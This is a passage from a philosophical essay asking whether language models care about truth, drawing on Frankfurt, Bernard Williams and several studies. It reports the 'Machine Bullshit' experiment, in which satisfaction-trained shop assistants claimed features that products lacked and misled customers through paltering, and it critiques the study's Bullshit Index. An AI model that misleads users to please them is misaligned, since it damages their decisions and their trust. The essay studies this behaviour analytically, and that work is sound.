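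This is a sensible way to sort outputs, but it loses a distinction that Frankfurt wanted to keep. An astronomer who measures carefully with a faulty instrument may report a number that furthers no aim of the inquiry, and that number would then count as bullshit, just as a fraud's would. If a model invents birthdays for obscure people, about one in 365 will be right by luck, and those won't count as bullshit.

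Wyatt deals with lucky guesses by defining *bullshitting* separately, as running a process that produces bullshit more often than not. The same model would then be bullshitting about obscure birthdays but not about capital cities. Users could find that distinction very useful, but it doesn't establish whether the model cares about truth, just as an astronomer's error rate wouldn't establish whether the astronomer does.

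### Three cases against the first premise

A digital thermometer gives a reading when the temperature is within its range and an error message when it isn't, so it treats cases where it has grounds for a reading differently from cases where it has none. If premise 1 were a complete definition of caring about truth, the thermometer would care about truth, so the premise can only state a necessary condition.

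A student could recite a correct textbook and give the page number for every sentence, yet have no interest in whether any of it is true. Such a student would recite a misprint just as readily and wouldn't notice if one chapter contradicted another.

The hardest case for the premise is a patient who *confabulates*. After some kinds of brain damage, people describe events that never happened, with no intention to deceive. A patient who has been in hospital for a month may give a detailed account of yesterday at the office. He treats the false memory just like a real one, so by premise 1 he doesn't care about truth. That seems unfair to someone who is doing his best to answer honestly. If a nurse shows him the ward's records and he is troubled and takes back the story, it is natural to say that he cares about the truth but has lost a means of recognizing it. That description fits less well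 if he shrugs and offers another story.

Like the patient, healthy people get no inner warning when they are confidently wrong. Someone who sincerely repeats the false claim that people use only ten per cent of their brains does not sense that it differs from their true beliefs. If caring about truth required treating every false claim differently from true ones, nobody would care about truth.

A more plausible version of premise 1 is that caring requires at least a disposition to treat grounded and ungrounded assertions differently when one can tell them apart. This version weakens the connection to premise 2, because a person can have a disposition without currently being able to act on it. The argument therefore has much less force against a system that can sometimes tell the difference. It still has force against a system that never could, on any subject, because it is unclear what a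 disposition would amount to if it could never operate.

### Sincerity and accuracy

In *Truth and Truthfulness* (2002), the philosopher Bernard Williams divided truthfulness into two virtues. *Accuracy* is taking the trouble to get one's beliefs right, which includes resisting wishful thinking and looking things up. *Sincerity* is saying what one believes. A person can have one without the other. The confabulating patient is sincere but not accurate, and a skilled liar has to be accurate to deceive people effectively.

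Frankfurt thought that people who had lost faith in objective truth were giving up on correctness and settling for sincerity. *Frankfurt on Bullshit* (Harper's, 2008) reprints his complaint about this retreat from "the ideal of correctness". On the essay's last page, reproduced in *On Bullshit* (Batista, 2020), he rejects the assumption that facts about ourselves are easier to know than other facts. He concludes that "sincerity itself is bullshit" because our natures are "elusively insubstantial".

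A language model's report that it remembered an answer is something like sincerity, and models' reports about themselves are often unreliable. Even an accurate report would help the user little if the model had remembered a popular misconception.

### Does caring require knowledge of origin?

Someone might read thousands of books and forget where she read anything. Asked when the Battle of Lepanto took place, she easily answers 1571, but she can't say whether she read the date or worked it out from other dates. She has learned, though, that answers that come to her this easily are nearly always right and that slower ones are often wrong, so she states the easy ones and looks up the rest.

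She obviously cares about truth, even though, unlike the student, she knows only how reliable her answers are and not where they came from. Premise 2 is therefore plausible only if "the difference" means a difference in reliability. An argument that starts from a model's inability to distinguish recall from interpolation must also show that the model can't estimate its reliability in some other way.

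A belief's origin can still provide information that ease of recall doesn't. Humble Knowledge's *Large Language Epistemology* describes a person who grows up on a spaceship and knows forests only from its library. She will be highly reliable as long as she sticks to what the library contains. Some of her own inferences about forests will be odd, and she can't visit a forest to find out which. She has never tested her confidence against real forests, so she may be just as confident in the bad inferences. A signal that she had gone beyond the books would be valuable, because she has no track record to use instead.

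The essay compares models to this reader because they learn from descriptions of the world. The comparison is weaker for a model that can discover its errors by running code or searching for evidence. It fits best when a model answers from its weights on a subject where nobody has measured its accuracy. Then the answer's origin may be the only guide to its reliability.

### A habit of checking

Suppose a mathematician wakes up with a guess at a theorem. She doesn't know where it came from or how likely it is to be true. She spends the morning looking for a proof and announces the result only after finding one. Her conduct is a good example of caring about truth, even though she had neither kind of knowledge when the guess first occurred to her.

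Her habit of checking replaced both, but only under three conditions. She has to check every guess or know which ones need it. The check must be able to expose her error, which a second look in the same mood may not do. She also has to hold back what fails, and call a guess a conjecture if she can neither prove nor refute it. After the check, she has access to the difference between what she has proved and what she hasn't. The case therefore supports premise 2, but it shows that the access can come from outside, after she has had the idea.

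A language model could meet the same conditions without any internal signal. If it sends every proof to a proof checker and presents as proved only what passes, it treats grounded and ungrounded claims differently. Most claims in ordinary conversation can't be checked this way. A search won't find an unpublished birthday, and a second model may share the first one's mistake. A system without signals would have to hedge everything it couldn't check, which would make it reliable but not very useful.

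If a company uses a filter to remove any reference missing from a library catalogue before users see it, the model still invents references, and the care for truth is the company's. A model has something much closer to the mathematician's habit if it looks up references, quotations and dates without being told to, and corrects itself when it finds a mistake three answers later, although its developers gave it that habit through training.

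### No signal, or a signal that makes no difference

Premise 3 is false as a general claim, since familiarity signals affect whether Gemma and Claude answer questions about a name. It is closer to true for false associations with famous people, where the known signals are weak. So a model may have the access that premise 2 requires for one question and lack it for another.

When a model gives a false answer, it may have had no internal signal that anything was wrong, or it may have had one that didn't affect what it wrote. Suppose two models each answer 100 questions and get 40 wrong. The first has no signal, so it could avoid all 40 errors by abstaining only if it also gave up its 60 right answers. The second has a perfect signal but doesn't use it when answering. It could have withheld the 40 wrong answers and kept all 60 right ones.

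The two models are equally unreliable to a user, but the second shows a worse failure of care. The first has no signal that separates true statements from false ones, so, like the patient, it can't act on information it doesn't have. The second has such a signal, but the signal doesn't affect its output, which very nearly fits Frankfurt's definition of bullshit. The second could also become worse than careless, because a system that can tell which of its statements are false could learn to mislead selectively. An engineer would still prefer the second, since further training might connect an existing signal to the answers, while a missing signal requires new information.

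We can say that a model is "ignoring" a signal only if the signal can influence its answers, which isn't true of everything a probe can read. One way to show this influence is possible is to find a model that used the information before some further training and largely stopped using it afterwards.

### Training a sales assistant to please

*Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment of this kind, based on 1,200 scenarios from a simulated online shop. An assistant sees details of three products, but the customer sees only the prices and asks about a feature, such as whether a television has an OLED screen. For the cheapest product, the researchers varied the assistant's prompt so that the feature was present, absent or not specified, which made 3,600 scenarios in total.

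The study tested two Llama models before and after reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model to produce answers that people rate highly. Here the training aimed at immediate user satisfaction. Another language model judged what the assistant had told the customer. The table gives the percentage of cases in which the assistant claimed that the product had the feature.

| Information in the prompt | Llama 3 8B, before | Llama 3 8B, after | Llama 2 7B, before | Llama 2 7B, after |
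|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature present | 87.5 | 97.8 | 76.5 | 94.5 |
| Not specified | 20.9 | 84.5 | 22.3 | 79.1 |
| Feature absent | 11.8 | 67.9 | 18.8 | 70.9 |

Before the extra training, both models treated claims with grounds very differently from claims without them. Afterwards, most of that difference was gone. Premise 3 can't explain the change, because the models still had access to the same information, in plain text in their prompts. Liang and colleagues conclude that the model had become "uncommitted to reporting" the truth more than confused about it. Llama 3 still claimed the feature 30 percentage points more often when it was present than when it was absent, so it had not become wholly indifferent either.

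After training, more than 80 per cent of the model's responses received the top satisfaction rating, a large increase. *The Polite Liar* (DeVilling, 2025) argues that we should expect this because human raters prefer fluent and confident answers, so "truth carries no gradient" in the reward. The sales experiment is consistent with this explanation, but it doesn't justify DeVilling's wider claim that such training makes models indifferent to truth by design. Developers can also penalise wrong answers and reward abstention, and the experiment used small models from 2023 and 2024, trained on satisfaction alone.

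The most harmful tactic in the experiment was *paltering*, which means misleading someone with true statements. For example, an assistant might mention an investment fund's strong past returns but leave out its high risks. Paltering became much more common after training, and the associated loss in the quality of users' decisions rose from 0.49 to 0.89 on the study's scale. A language model assigned these labels. It matched the majority of human judges in 70 to 90 per cent of cases, but the humans agreed poorly with one another.

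Paltering is a problem for premise 1. A palterer is careful to say only true things, and so treats true statements very differently from false ones, but does not care whether the listener ends up with a true belief. We usually want someone who gives advice to care about more than whether their own sentences are true.

### What the Bullshit Index measures

Liang and colleagues also propose a number for indifference to truth. For each statement, p is the probability that the model gives to its being true when the researchers put it as a multiple-choice question. They treat p as the model's belief. The claim y is 1 if the model tells the user that the statement is true, and 0 if it tells the user that it is false. The *Bullshit Index* is

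BI = 1 − |r|, where r = (μ₁ − μ₀)/σ × √(q(1 − q)).

Here μ₁ is the average belief in the statements the model claims are true, μ₀ is the average for those it claims are false, σ is the standard deviation of the beliefs, and q is the share of statements it claims are true. The quantity r is an ordinary correlation between belief and claim. The index is 0 if the claims follow the beliefs exactly and 1 if the two are unrelated.

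Suppose a model gives a probability of 0.9 to five product features and 0.1 to five others. If it confirms the first five to the customer and denies the rest, then μ₁ = 0.9, μ₀ = 0.1, σ = 0.4 and q = 0.5, so r = 1 and the index is 0. If after training it also confirms four of the improbable features, μ₁ falls to 0.54, q rises to 0.9, r falls to 0.33, and the index rises to 0.67. In the shop scenarios, Liang and colleagues found that training on human feedback raised the index by 0.285 (95 per cent interval 0.216 to 0.355).

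The index measures how far claims depend on beliefs, which is not quite the same as indifference to truth. A liar who always states the opposite of what he believes scores 0, because r is −1. Liang and colleagues intend this, since Frankfurt's liar does pay attention to the truth, and he can be identified by the sign of r. But someone who forms beliefs at random, never checks them and reports them faithfully also scores 0, and that person is surely indifferent to truth. In Williams's terms, the index measures something close to sincerity and leaves out accuracy, so a model that confidently believes and states a popular misconception would get a perfect score.

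The index also doesn't reflect the direction of the errors. If the model in the example confirmed only one of the five probable features and denied all nine others, its index would again be 0.67, even though its errors would now undersell the product. And because y has only two values, the formula can't represent "I'm not sure", which is often the most careful answer.

The paper's highest scores, 0.952 for GPT-4o-mini and 0.987 for GPT-4o, deserve the least weight. They come from a test with 100 kinds of assistant, in which the researchers used only scenarios where the prompt stated a flaw in the product. A model that recognised the flaw each time would have nearly the same belief throughout, and with so little variation a low correlation is weak evidence of indifference. The printed correlations, −0.48 and −0.13, also don't match the scores. They would give indices of 0.52 and 0.87, so they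 are probably ten times too large in magnitude. The table of claims before and after training is much better evidence, and it doesn't depend on the index.

In *Measuring Bullshit in the Language Games played by ChatGPT*, Trevisan, Giddens and colleagues (2024) instead apply statistical analysis to the text itself, which avoids any assumption about a model's beliefs. But a measure based only on wording can't distinguish a remembered birthday from an invented one if the two sentences read alike, and on Frankfurt's account bullshit and honest speech can use the same words.

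### Desires, consciousness and dispositions

Many people would object that a useful disposition isn't enough for caring about truth, because caring about something means that it matters to you. A thermometer that can show an error message has a useful disposition, but nothing matters to it. On this view, a system that cares about truth must at least want to get things right, and perhaps must be able to feel bothered when it doesn't.

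In *Chatbot apologies*, Magnus, Buccella and D'Cruz (2025) make the related argument that a chatbot's words of sympathy "do not issue from any feeling on its part". They report the common view that sincere assertion requires a belief and an intention to communicate it, and they doubt that chatbots have either. They also cite Iwan Williams and Tim Bayne, who argue that the models behind advanced chatbots probably have states that are at least somewhat belief-like. Even if Williams and Bayne are right, a belief isn't a desire, so a model could represent that a date is wrong without wanting to avoid stating it.

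The opposing view is that we judge whether people care about truth by what they do. A careful colleague checks figures that nobody else will check, admits mistakes and doesn't change the results to please the boss. DeVilling applies this standard to machines and treats intellectual humility as a set of "functional dispositions in output", without attributing mental states. These dispositions include expressing uncertainty that matches the system's confidence and declining to assert what it can't justify.

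In one of DeVilling's examples, a model answers 50 trivia questions with 70 per cent confidence and gets 35 right, so its confidence is perfectly calibrated. But it states every answer without expressing any doubt, and a user who trusts it will be wrong 30 per cent of the time. A second model is right just as often but tells the user when it isn't sure. On the dispositional view, only the second model behaves as if it cares about truth, although both have the same information.

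The thermometer is a serious objection to the view that dispositions suffice, and a simple list of good behaviours won't answer it. Someone who holds this view has to require that the dispositions extend to unfamiliar subjects, lead the system to look for evidence that it might be wrong, and hold up when a false answer would please the user more. The thermometer meets none of these requirements. The sales assistants partly met them before their extra training, and much less so afterwards. A defender of the other view can reply that a system could meet all of them without being conscious, and that no behavioural experiment could rule this out.

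The disagreement is partly about what we want the word "care" for. When we are deciding whether to rely on an answer, the system's dispositions matter, not whether it felt concern while checking the answer. Magnus and colleagues similarly accept, for the sake of argument, that users can treat a chatbot's statements as if they were testimony, because the point is to learn about the world. An apology is different because its value depends on the one who apologises. Blame and gratitude are more like apologies, so the richer notion of caring may be right for them.

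If caring requires desire or consciousness, premises 1 to 3 are irrelevant to the conclusion. The conclusion might still be true of language models, but a missing signal would not be the reason, and adding a perfect one would not change it. On the dispositional view, both the signals and how the system uses them matter. The confabulating patient, who lacks a signal but takes back his story when he sees the records, then has a better claim to care about truth than a model that has the signal and gives the date anyway.
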